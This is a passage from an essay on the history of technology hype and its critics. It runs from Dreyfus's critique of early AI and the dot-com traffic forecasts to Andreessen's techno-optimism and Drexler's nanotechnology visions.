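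Muehlhauser thinks it is too simple to summarise this history, as people commonly do, as two rounds of hype, each followed by an AI winter in which funding and interest fell sharply. His sources give different dates for the start of the first winter, and one historian, Nils Nilsson, describes 1975 to 1985 as a boom. A student who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, a year after the Lighthill report, remembered explosive growth. Machine translation in America and most AI research in Britain did have a winter, but other parts of the field carried on, and some grew.

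During the first boom, in the 1950s and 1960s, several leading researchers expected machines with something like general human intelligence within decades. The excitement of the second boom, in the 1980s, was mostly about selling narrow programs. Muehlhauser found only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers tried to restrain the second boom at the time. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott and others warned colleagues that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

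Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar view from documents and interviews with 25 British specialists. He argues that AI is a collection of applications, many of which kept developing through the supposed winters, and that hype tended to move from one social group to another instead of disappearing. He also objects to the winter metaphor because it implies that another winter will follow.

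Muehlhauser relied heavily on other people's histories and calls his own study non-systematic, so the details may change. But if he is right about the 1980s, there was only one clear episode, rather than two or three, in which experts expected human-level AI far too soon, and one episode is little evidence for estimating a base rate.

### What Dreyfus argued

In 1964 Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when RAND, a research organisation that worked largely for the American military, hired him as a consultant to evaluate its AI research. According to Brey (2001), the contact came through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND.

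Dreyfus first reviewed the field's record and found early success followed by stagnation in one area after another. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described their chess program as good in the opening, but a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in 1960. A prominent scientist had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof showed that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

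To explain the pattern, Dreyfus looked at how people solve the same problems. In a transcript that Simon had used, a chess player says he notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, and only then begins working through moves. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed. By Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate, people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly have checked every possibility consciously. If he had done so unconsciously, it was unclear why he would switch to a slow, conscious method halfway through. Dreyfus concluded that the player first "zeroed in" on part of the board, guided by information at the edge of his attention, and then "counted out" the moves, which was the only one of the two steps that programs could do.

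People can also tell what is essential in a problem. When Newell, Shaw and Simon gave a program some ability to plan, they themselves sorted its twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. In Dreyfus's view, this sorting was the part of the work that required insight, and the programmers had done it for the machine.

A programmer who tries to write such judgement down as rules cannot list in advance every fact that might matter. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past form, but on a particular day it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checked every such fact would never place the bet. Another program could select the relevant facts, but it would need its own rules about relevance, and those would need further rules, without end. Language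 raises a related problem. Each word in a sentence gets part of its meaning from the others, so a machine that has to fix the meaning of one word before moving to the next needs meanings it has not yet worked out. People avoid this problem because they can leave a word vague until they need it to be precise.

Dreyfus predicted that computers would do well at rote association and at simple formal tasks such as logic and checkers. He expected them to make little headway in chess and Go, which have exact rules but too many possibilities to calculate. He considered everyday language, proper translation, riddles and the recognition of varied patterns "totally intractable" for digital computers.

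He thought researchers stayed optimistic because of what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps. If so, any failure means only that nobody has written the right program yet. In the book that grew out of the paper, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus distinguished four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like on-off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind processes bits of information by formal rules. The epistemological assumption is that people can express all knowledge as such rules, whether or not the mind uses them. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts that mean the same in every situation.

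Dreyfus countered these with an account of skill drawn largely from the philosophers Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein. A carpenter using a hammer relies on a trained body, a purpose and a workshop full of things that make sense together, rather than on a list of facts about hammers. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), suggests that a child learns how liquids behave by playing with them for years and remembering typical cases, and that there may be no theory of everyday physics for a programmer to find. The brothers held that beginners follow rules but experts have mostly left them behind.

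Dreyfus is also known for a simpler argument about forecasting. In 1965 he joked that by the AI researchers' definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree was on his way to the moon. The mistake is to assume that early success with a method means the method will eventually reach the goal, as if the man could get to the moon by climbing higher. Bar-Hillel called this the first-step fallacy, and *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) traces it through the later history of AI.

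### The reply from MIT

Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously, and most of the AI researchers at MIT shunned Dreyfus. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, recalled that he was the only member of the AI community willing to be seen having lunch with Dreyfus. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT's AI laboratory, wrote the fullest reply in a long memo of January 1968.

Papert accused Dreyfus of getting the facts wrong, defaming Simon, and writing about programs that he did not understand. He said that his own "maiden Aunt Agatha" also believed that machines could never think, but gave more honest reasons. Papert also made serious arguments. He complained that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work. He pointed out that human gamblers also overlook a horse's allergies, so Dreyfus was asking machines for an infallibility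 that people lack. He also noted that Dreyfus never considered the size of computers. A task that was too much for the "puny machines" of the 1950s might be possible for a machine with a million times their capacity.

Papert made his best-known point against Dreyfus with a chess game. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

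Dreyfus was right about the wording, but Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was a significant advance. If it was, the barrier that Dreyfus thought was near had already moved. If it was not, because the program had yet to become world champion, then a machine could reach ordinary human competence without Dreyfus admitting that he had been wrong. One amateur's defeat is weak evidence about the limits of AI, but it does show that Dreyfus had relied on old reports to judge the state of computer chess, his most detailed example.

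Papert was less convincing when he wrote that there was no stagnation, five years before Lighthill reported much disappointment inside the field. His reply also barely addressed the argument about context. Newell conceded years later, in a passage that Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, that the published answers "have simply not engaged this issue". *AI prediction case study 2*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have allowed that some of Dreyfus's analysis might be correct.

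### Two closer observers

Dreyfus worked mainly from published papers, while the anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent most of a decade, from 1986, in laboratories where people built expert systems and medical software. Her essays appeared together in *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001), after her death.

Forsythe watched "knowledge engineers" turn a specialist's knowledge into rules. They talked about extracting it, as if it were a mineral, and when the work went slowly they tended to blame the expert for being inarticulate. They usually relied on interviews with a few specialists. An anthropologist would also have watched the specialists work, because people leave out much of what they do when they describe it. The engineers similarly overlooked part of their own work, counting writing code as real work but not the meetings, teaching and conversation that filled much of their day. In one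 project, the designers set out to help patients by explaining migraine to them, but built in mostly what doctors thought patients should know.

Forsythe studied only a few laboratories, but her evidence fills a gap in Dreyfus's argument that rules must leave something out. She could describe who left it out and why they did not notice the omission.

Philip Agre, a critic from within the field, took his doctorate in AI at MIT in the 1980s. *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) describes how he learned to think differently from his teachers. While trying to model everyday routines, he kept detailed notes on his own routines and found that he seldom made the kind of plans that AI programs made. He turned to philosophy and social theory for help, but at first he found the books almost impenetrable because he read every sentence as if it specified a mechanism he could build.

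Agre's explanation of why criticism had little effect on the field is more useful than accusing researchers of arrogance. Researchers gave parts of their programs everyday names such as "planning" and "knowledge". Each word had a precise meaning inside the program and a vague one outside it, and people could switch between the two without noticing. In the vague sense, almost any sensible behaviour could count as planning. Researchers also expected any alternative to be another program, so a critic who didn't have one seemed to have nothing to offer. *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2024) finds the same ambiguity in present-day promises about AI, which depend on words like "learning" and "autonomous".

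Agre and David Chapman built an alternative called Pengi, a program that played a video game without planning ahead. It reacted to things according to their role at that moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me". Dreyfus admired the idea but objected that Agre and Chapman had still decided in advance what could matter to Pengi, which did not learn.

### Rules, learning and language models

Dreyfus has won the argument about hand-written rules. The biggest test was Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984, in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. After more than three decades and millions of entries, it had not produced anything like general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 paper he judged its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons".

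Modern AI instead uses neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Frank Rosenblatt built early versions in the 1950s. Minsky and Papert published a mathematical critique of the simplest kind in 1969, and funding for the approach almost disappeared. When the approach revived in the 1980s, Dreyfus and Dreyfus cautiously welcomed it. They wrote that if networks with many layers succeeded, researchers would have to give up the idea that intelligent behaviour requires a theory of the world.

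By that standard, the success of learning systems vindicates him, most clearly in Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its network had learned which moves looked promising, and its search worked through their consequences, which is very close to zeroing in and then counting out.

But AlphaGo ran on digital computers, and so do the language models that now translate, solve riddles and answer questions about horses with allergies. Dreyfus had claimed that digital computers could do none of this. Muehlhauser reads him charitably, as talking only about digital computers programmed with the methods of the time, and parts of the 1965 paper support this. Dreyfus quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a machine in which no single component has an easily described job, which is a fair description of a neural network. He also grants that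 a digital computer could in principle simulate such a machine, but dismisses the possibility because the calculation would take too long. Papert's complaint about numbers was right here, since by 2015 an ordinary smartphone was about three million times as fast as the IBM 704, a leading computer of the 1950s. Yet Papert himself had helped turn the field away from neural networks, the kind of program that would benefit most from faster computers.

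The Dreyfus brothers also doubted that networks would generalise as people do. A network learns from examples, but any set of examples fits many different rules, and people agree on the sensible one because they have similar bodies, needs and upbringings. The brothers saw two ways for a machine to acquire this sense of what is appropriate. Its designers could build it in, but the machine would then fail outside the situations they had foreseen. Alternatively, the machine could learn from its own experience, which would require something like a human body and human desires. Language models learn in a way the brothers did not discuss. They train on an enormous written record of other people's experience, and further training on human judgements adjusts their answers.

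Philosophers who draw on Dreyfus disagree about how much this changes. Ragnar Fjelland argued in 2020, before the present chatbots, that computers cannot attain general human intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture, and so are not in the world. Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), accepts that machine learning has overcome much of what was wrong with the older programs. He calls what it achieves "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for a being that cares whether its beliefs are true of the world. This distinction may well hold as a claim about understanding, whatever the test results. The Dreyfus brothers' doubt about what machines without bodies can do has held up poorly as a forecast for language and programming. It remains more plausible for physical work, where skill depends on touch and movement.

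The first-step argument still holds, and it applies to anyone who extends a curve of test scores without asking what the tests leave out. But it does not show whether a particular obstacle exists. In the abstract of his 2012 paper, Dreyfus wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. Later that year a neural network won the main international image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the present boom began. His 1965 paper was stronger because he examined particular programs and identified what they could not do, making claims that later researchers could check.

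## The Californian Ideology, the dot-com boom and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

As the market for expert systems weakened in the late 1980s, many computer enthusiasts came to expect more from computer networks than from artificial intelligence. They hoped networks would free people from large organisations, and investors soon hoped for profits. In August 1995 Netscape, the browser company Marc Andreessen had co-founded, first sold shares to the public, and their price more than doubled on the first day.

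Weeks later the London magazine Mute published an attack on this outlook by two media theorists at the University of Westminster. Barbrook and Cameron (1995), in *The Californian Ideology*, argued that a "bizarre fusion" of hippie culture and Silicon Valley business had become the accepted way to think about computers. They thought this view got the history of computing wrong and promised a future that would suit only a minority.

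### How hippies and free-marketeers came to agree

Barbrook and Cameron start their history in "The Californian Ideology" on 15 May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 people needed hospital treatment. They wanted to know how, twenty-five years later, political heirs of both sides had come to read Wired magazine and look forward to the same digital future.

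Some of the 1960s radicals had read the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who taught that electronic media would by their nature weaken big business and big government. They expected an "electronic agora", where everyone could speak without fear of censorship. Conservatives such as Newt Gingrich, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, borrowed McLuhan's idea but expected an electronic marketplace, where everyone could trade without interference from the state. These hopes conflict, since the radicals wanted a gift economy to replace the corporations that the conservatives wanted to free from state interference.

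Technological determinism allowed people to hold both visions. If technology brings freedom by itself, nobody has to decide which kind of freedom to build, and believers can put off their disagreement indefinitely. Barbrook and Cameron write that the ideology resolves the conflict by "believing in both visions at the same time".

Barbrook and Cameron thought the Californian Ideology appealed to programmers, engineers and designers who earned good money and largely controlled their own working day, but lived from one fixed-term contract to the next. In their account, these workers had inherited the hippies' dislike of bosses but could not reject the market because they depended on it for a living. In an interview in Schneider's *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), Barbrook explained that he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's course to do any research in the San Francisco Bay Area,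 and had worked from books, magazines and the internet. Their account of what these workers believed is therefore an informed guess. The journalist David Hudson objected in 1996 that people in the industry held many different ideologies and that Wired did not speak for them all.

The historical part of the essay is stronger. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that the American government paid for most of the internet's development during its first twenty years, and that IBM built its first programmable computer because the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. Hobbyists invented the personal computer. California itself depended on public irrigation, highways and universities, and on billions of dollars in weapons contracts. (Their earliest example, a British government grant for Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, is a poor one, since Babbage never finished the machine.)

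In the longer version of the essay, which circulated on the mailing list Nettime, Barbrook and Cameron say more about the people left out of the story. Non-union workers assembled chips in unhealthy factories, immigrants picked crops and looked after children, and telephone companies neglected poor districts when building new networks. Enthusiasts often promised a "Jeffersonian democracy" online. Barbrook and Cameron replied that Thomas Jefferson had owned nearly 200 slaves and had installed a dumb waiter at his house that brought up his dinner without his having to see who had cooked it.

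Louis Rossetto, the publisher of Wired, answered that the essay showed "profound ignorance of economics" and that Europe's state technology projects had almost all been disasters. Both sides could be right, because public money may start an industry that public agencies would later run badly. Barbrook and Cameron's preferred alternative was Minitel, an online service that the French state telephone company launched in 1981. The company gave free terminals to customers who did without a paper directory, and millions of people used them to book tickets, chat and organise politically. But the web overtook Minitel, which closed in 2012. Barbrook told Schneider that a European version might have put the internet on a different path, though he granted that getting the national telephone monopolies to work together would have been really difficult.

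The essay also contains forecasts. Barbrook and Cameron feared a lasting "apartheid" between the information-rich and the information-poor, but the gap in basic access has mostly closed, at least in rich countries. About half of American adults used the internet in 2000, and more than nine in ten did by the early 2020s. Barbrook and Cameron also wrote that nobody could mechanise the labour of skilled digital workers, which looks doubtful now that even a sceptic like Karpf finds AI coding tools useful.

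Barbrook and Cameron's doubt that the agora and the marketplace would both arrive as promised has held up better. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, trace how the agora turned into social media and the marketplace into an economy of large platforms. The publisher's description of *The Internet Revolution*, a 2015 reissue of Barbrook and Cameron's essay, goes further and says that the corporate takeover of the internet and the exposure of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency vindicated the essay. The takeover supports the essay, but a government carried out the surveillance, and Barbrook and Cameron had wanted governments to do more.

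### Winner, Turner and Morozov

In 1984, the political theorist Langdon Winner had attacked a simpler belief. He coined the word "mythinformation" for the almost religious conviction that computers and easy access to information will automatically produce a better world. This conviction assumes that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that spreading information therefore makes power more equal. Winner thought several of these assumptions were wrong. Someone can read everything a company publishes and still have no influence over what it does. He expected computers to benefit mainly the organisations that already had the money and staff to exploit them. People can check this prediction about power by looking at who gained from computers.

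Barbrook and Cameron thought that the enthusiasts of the 1990s had abandoned the ideals of the counterculture. The historian Fred Turner saw more continuity. His book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) distinguishes the New Left, who marched and organised, from the "New Communalists", who moved to communes and hoped to change society by changing people's minds. In his account, the communalists had always admired technology and avoided politics. Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, first published in 1968, offered them practical tools alongside books on cybernetics, a science of feedback and control with roots in wartime military research. Brand later helped found the WELL, an early online forum, and people from his circle wrote for *Wired*. Many of the communes soon failed, and Turner notes that groups without formal rules often came under charismatic leaders and left the housework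 to women.

In an earlier paper, *Cyberspace as the New Frontier*, Turner agreed with Barbrook and Cameron that talk of an electronic frontier partly served the interests of a rising elite. He added that it helped members of this elite cope with their own anxieties about changing work and frequent moves, which suggests that people can sincerely believe a story that also profits them.

In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the term "solutionism" for the habit of recasting complicated social matters as tidy problems with computable solutions. One of his examples is BinCam, a kitchen bin with a smartphone in its lid. The phone photographed the rubbish, strangers paid online judged how well the household recycled, and the results went on Facebook. Morozov's criticism applies even if BinCam worked. He asked what happens to people's sense of duty when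 they recycle for points, and why the designers had chosen to fix households rather than, say, the companies that make the packaging.

This objection can apply even to a gadget that works perfectly, so it is harder to answer than a complaint that a technology did not work as promised. It is also easier to overuse. For example, poverty and crowding help disease spread, but a vaccine can prevent an epidemic without reducing either. Morozov gives little guidance on how to recognise when a technical fix is enough.

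### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

None of these critics asked how fast the internet was growing, which mattered most to investors. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated a widespread claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow by a factor of $2^{365/100} \approx 12.6$ in a year and $2^{1095/100} \approx 1{,}980$ in three years.

The same year, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimated that traffic was growing by about 100 per cent a year. At that rate, it would be 8 times as large after three years. A company that built a network for the first forecast but received the traffic of the second would use about 0.4 per cent of its capacity.

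The two researchers worked for AT&T, an established telephone company whose newer rivals benefited from the popular claim, and most internet providers kept their figures secret. But anyone could have seen that the claim was wrong. Odlyzko showed this with a short calculation in *Internet growth*, an article that first appeared in November 2000. At the end of 1994, the internet's main network, which the government had funded and measured until then, carried about 15 terabytes a month. If traffic had doubled every three months, as one version of the claim held, it would have multiplied almost 17 million-fold in six years. Divided among 500 million users, a generous estimate, that would be about 1.5 million bits per second for each person, day and night. Most people had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day. For the version in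 which traffic doubled every 100 days, the same method gives roughly 360,000 bits per second, which is still absurd.

Other estimates fell in between. The consulting firm RHK estimated growth at about 200 per cent a year. Lawrence Roberts, who had led the creation of the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, found that traffic on the largest networks was doubling every six months, according to figures on a Columbia University page. The same page includes a 1997 email in which Vinton Cerf, another internet pioneer, put growth at 100 per cent a year on the network of his employer, MCI.

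| Estimate | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.6 times | about 1,980 times |
| Roberts | 4 times | 64 times |
| RHK | 3 times | 27 times |
| Coffman and Odlyzko | 2 times | 8 times |

Even the highest of the rival estimates is about thirty times lower than the popular claim after three years.

The popular claim had a basis in 1995 and 1996, when traffic did double every three or four months for a while, but people kept repeating the rate after it had fallen. Some of them may also have broadened the claim. When Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers about the episode years later, Yu (2010), in *off-topic*, recalled that the original statement concerned only the traffic of one provider, UUNet, over a limited period. Yu thought it unfair to assume that anyone had set out to mislead the public.

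The error still influenced decisions. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of optical fibre could not possibly keep up. Odlyzko thought the same belief encouraged people to invest in every new internet company, because no price seems too high for being first in a market that grows sixteenfold each year. He observed that new online products still took about a decade to become widespread, with the web as the main exception.

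Companies laid far more fibre than they needed, while better equipment let each strand carry more. Traffic did not rise to use the added capacity. On a link between Switzerland and the United States that Odlyzko examined, capacity tripled at the end of 1998, but after a brief spurt traffic returned to its usual growth rate of just under 90 per cent a year.

The Nasdaq index fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *Growth of the Internet*, date the telecommunications crash to the moment when investors realised how far capacity exceeded demand. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 with listed assets of about $22 billion, and a Singaporean company bought a majority of it in 2003 for $250 million. WorldCom, the owner of UUNet, went bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud.

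The fibre remained usable. If traffic doubles every year, demand catches up with a tenfold excess of capacity in a little over three years ($\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$), and Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to roughly balance within a few years. Growth slowed somewhat during the 2000s, so it took longer. But cheap long-distance capacity was available when YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and the fibre mostly benefited people other than those who had paid for it.

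### Carlota Perez and the useful bubble

The economist Carlota Perez thinks this sequence is normal. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five revolutions since the 1770s: mechanised cotton mills, railways, steel and electricity, mass production, and computing. Each takes about half a century.

In Perez's model, a revolution begins when something important becomes cheap, as computing did after Intel released its first microprocessor in 1971. The early companies make large profits, which attract financiers tired of low returns in older industries. They invest more than the new industry can use well, share prices stop reflecting earnings, and the excess investment pays for infrastructure before it has enough customers. After the market crashes, managers who want steady production take over from financiers who want quick gains. Governments regulate finance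 and help create demand, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. Perez calls the years before the crash "installation" and those after it "deployment".

Perez's outline resembles Gartner's curve, but she gives causes for each stage and does not treat recovery as automatic, since much depends on what governments do after the crash.

Economists doubted such theories long before Perez's book. Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak argued in 1984 that anyone who believes in long technological waves has to show why innovations would cluster at the right times, why their effects would reach the whole economy, and why the pattern would repeat. Perez's theory rests on only five cases, and she has some freedom in dating them. The golden age it predicts did not follow the crash of 2000. When banks failed in 2008, she argued that the two crashes belonged to one long turning point.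 She may be right, but a model that can accommodate a second crash and a missing boom is difficult to refute.

It is also unclear whether infrastructure needs a bubble. The United States began its interstate highways in 1956 and paid for them with fuel taxes. Barbrook and Cameron wanted European governments to bring cheap fibre to every citizen, whereas the dot-com bubble mostly financed long-distance routes and left most homes with slow connections. Bubbles can also leave little that later industries can use, as the American housing boom of the 2000s did. People now apply Perez's model to AI spending, but they could not infer from a bubble alone whether deployment will follow.

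### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen had become one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors by the time he wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the most widely read recent statement of techno-optimism. He starts from the premise that everything good depends on economic growth, and argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, technology has to supply it. Free markets turn inventions into cheaper goods, which leave people with money to spend on new things, and meeting the new demand creates more work. He calls this cycle the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and says that it spirals upward for ever.

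He concludes that everyone should be brought up to the energy use of rich countries, that this should then be multiplied by a thousand, and that the world could support 50 billion people or more. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and describes deaths that faster progress in AI would have prevented as a form of murder. The ideas he calls enemies include existential risk, tech ethics, sustainability and the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back a technology until they have reason to think it safe.

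Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". Nordhaus did estimate 2.2 per cent for the American economy between 1948 and 2001. But the figure is an average, and it does not show how the other 98 per cent was divided or who bore harms that prices did not reflect.

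Andreessen also writes that technology drives wages up and that 300 years of history prove it. Wages did rise enormously over the whole period, but the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that between 1780 and 1840 output per British worker grew by 46 per cent while real wages grew by only 12 per cent. Wages caught up later, too late for people who had spent their working lives in those decades. Jones (2023), reporting on the manifesto for Fortune, noticed a similar omission, since its upward spiral does not account for market crashes like the one Andreessen lived through in 2000.

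The 1995 essay explains much of this. Andreessen ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Stewart Brand, Louis Rossetto and Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of Wired, placing himself in the Californian tradition. He also treats the market as a form of evolution, an idea Barbrook and Cameron had found in Wired. He gives public money a minor role and presents basic research as something that markets make affordable, although he wrote his first successful browser, Mosaic, at a publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois. His first example of a problem solved by technology is the Green Revolution, whose new varieties of wheat and rice came largely from institutes funded by governments and charitable foundations.

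Morozov's criticism also applies directly to Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem and lists isolation as a problem that the internet solved. Morozov would ask whether isolation is a material problem at all.

Other parts of the manifesto fit the old critique badly. Andreessen drops the electronic agora and promises abundance instead of the direct democracy the hippies promised. Barbrook and Cameron's ideologues thought political debate was a waste of time because technology would prevail anyway, whereas Andreessen fears it might fail. He blames technology's opponents for six decades of "demoralization", wants America to be militarily strong, and quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and "not predetermined". That view is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's image of a machine that spirals upward for ever. In 2024 he and his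 business partner, Ben Horowitz, publicly backed Donald Trump for president, so he evidently thinks the state matters.

Andreessen denies being a utopian and calls techno-optimism a material philosophy rather than a political one. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejects both claims. The manifesto lists socialism and central planning among its enemies, so the claim that it isn't political is hard to defend. Andreessen has a better case that he isn't a utopian. He clearly holds the first three of Gendron's four utopian beliefs, up to the end of scarcity, but in a (sub)section headed "Not Utopia, But Close Enough" he stops short of promising that this will end every social evil.

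### Facts and power

Correcting every figure in the manifesto would not address the disagreement that matters most to its critics. Better records can settle factual questions about the growth of internet traffic, the course of wages and the sources of research funding. Turner's history is also open to factual correction, since letters and interviews could show that he has misread the communalists.

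Morozov's main question is who gets to define a problem, and Barbrook and Cameron's is who should own and direct the network. These are questions about power, and facts alone can't settle them, because people also disagree about how much say workers, users and voters should have. For example, a warehouse worker's pay might rise after her employer installs software that times her every movement. She would be richer, as Andreessen would expect, but have less control over her day.

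Andreessen invests in technology companies, so he has an interest in lighter regulation. This is a reason to check his claims about growth carefully, but it isn't evidence against them.

### The case for optimism

Optimists have a strong factual case about the past. By the usual estimates, about four in ten children born in 1800 died before age five, and fewer than one in twenty do now. Global life expectancy has risen from around 30 years to over 70. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Few of the critics deny these gains, but they often write as if the gains needed no explanation.

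Danaher defends optimism partly by pointing to this range of measures. A critic who thinks income matters little may still care about infant deaths, illness, schooling or equal rights. If life has improved by all these measures, the critic can't dismiss the improvement by rejecting one of them. Danaher calls this strategy "pluralistic overwhelm". It also weakens the objection that people get used to whatever they have, because getting used to an improvement such as lower infant mortality makes people less satisfied with it but doesn't undo it.

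The environmental objection is harder for Danaher to answer. Optimists point out that a drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and under 13 grams by 2011, and argue that the economy can grow while using less material for each product. Critics reply that the number of cans also matters, and that total use of many resources keeps rising. Andreessen's evidence has the same weakness. He says that America's carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago, but its population has roughly tripled since then. Danaher does not settle the dispute, but suggests that an optimist need not commit to endless growth.

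Danaher's largest concession is that nobody can forecast technology reliably over long periods, so confidence that it will save us is a kind of faith. Confident pessimism has the same fault. He also agrees that technology alone is not enough, because a society needs institutions that choose which ideas to develop. Markets select profitable ideas, democracies select popular ones and science selects those that survive testing, but none of them selects directly for what is good. A smallpox vaccine, for example, had existed since 1796, but eradicating the disease took an international programme in which both the United States and the Soviet Union took part.

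Danaher defends a modest techno-optimism, which holds that it is possible, perhaps probable, that technology will help the good to prevail. Whether it does depends partly on what people do together, and believing that they can succeed makes them more likely to try. Andreessen's never-ending spiral is much closer to the strong form, which Danaher considers indefensible, although the passage from Deutsch would fit the modest form.

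The weak step in the argument is the claim that belief helps. Danaher draws on psychological studies in which optimistic patients with HIV or breast cancer, and people who idealised their partners, tended to do better. These studies looked at individuals managing their own lives, but groups can be confident about the wrong thing. The companies that laid the fibre were, and their confidence gave them less reason to check the traffic figures.

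## Nanotechnology and the objection to speculative ethics

On 21 January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in a speech at the California Institute of Technology and asked Congress for about $500 million to start it. Nanotechnology is work with matter at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. Clinton spoke about arranging atoms one by one. Strange Loop Canon's *A Progress Check* (2021) reprints the passage in which he showed the audience a picture of the Western hemisphere made of gold atoms.

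Funding for nanotechnology went mostly to chemists, physicists and materials scientists, but it was an engineer, Eric Drexler, who had made the word famous. He had promised far more than they did, and had also warned that the technology might destroy all life. Philosophers were soon debating the ethics of machines that nobody had built. One of them, Alfred Nordmann, objected that they were wasting their attention. Critics of AI-risk research now make a similar complaint.

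### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler revived an idea from a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Few people had discussed the lecture until then, according to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would position reactive molecules exactly so that they bonded where a designer wanted. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) summarises the book as claiming that assemblers would build anything with absolute precision and no pollution, bring people close to immortality and open up the solar system.

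Drexler argued from biology that molecular machines are possible, since every living cell contains ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to build proteins. He thought engineers could use proteins to build sturdier machines, and use those to build better ones, until they had a general-purpose assembler. Such a machine could also copy itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, the number of assemblers would double 36 times in ten hours, and one would become $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion. Drexler calculated that the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw materials first.

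Gut bacteria can double almost as fast, in about 20 minutes, but they have never come close to covering the planet because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler thought designed replicators might escape these limits. In a passage on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded to prepare society for such technologies, he warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People called this the "grey goo" problem.

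The historian Patrick McCray coined the word "visioneer" in *The Visioneers* (2012) for people like Drexler, who work out a distant technology in engineering detail and then campaign for it by founding organisations and courting journalists. As a student at MIT, Drexler had worked with the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who did the same for space colonies. Drexler's calculations were too detailed for scientists to dismiss him as a science-fiction writer, but he had no experiments to show them. By late 1998 a Nobel Prize winner was giving the keynote at Foresight's conference, and MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) asked whether nanoscience would leave Drexler behind.

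### How the word changed hands

The National Nanotechnology Initiative defined its subject by size, as the control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials often behave in unusual ways. This definition covered assemblers as well as sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* separates Drexler's "radical" version from the "incremental" and "evolutionary" kinds, such as better lasers and capsules that release a drug on demand, which were causing most of the excitement in laboratories and companies. According to The New Atlantis, however, American lawmakers who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind and thought they were investing in it.

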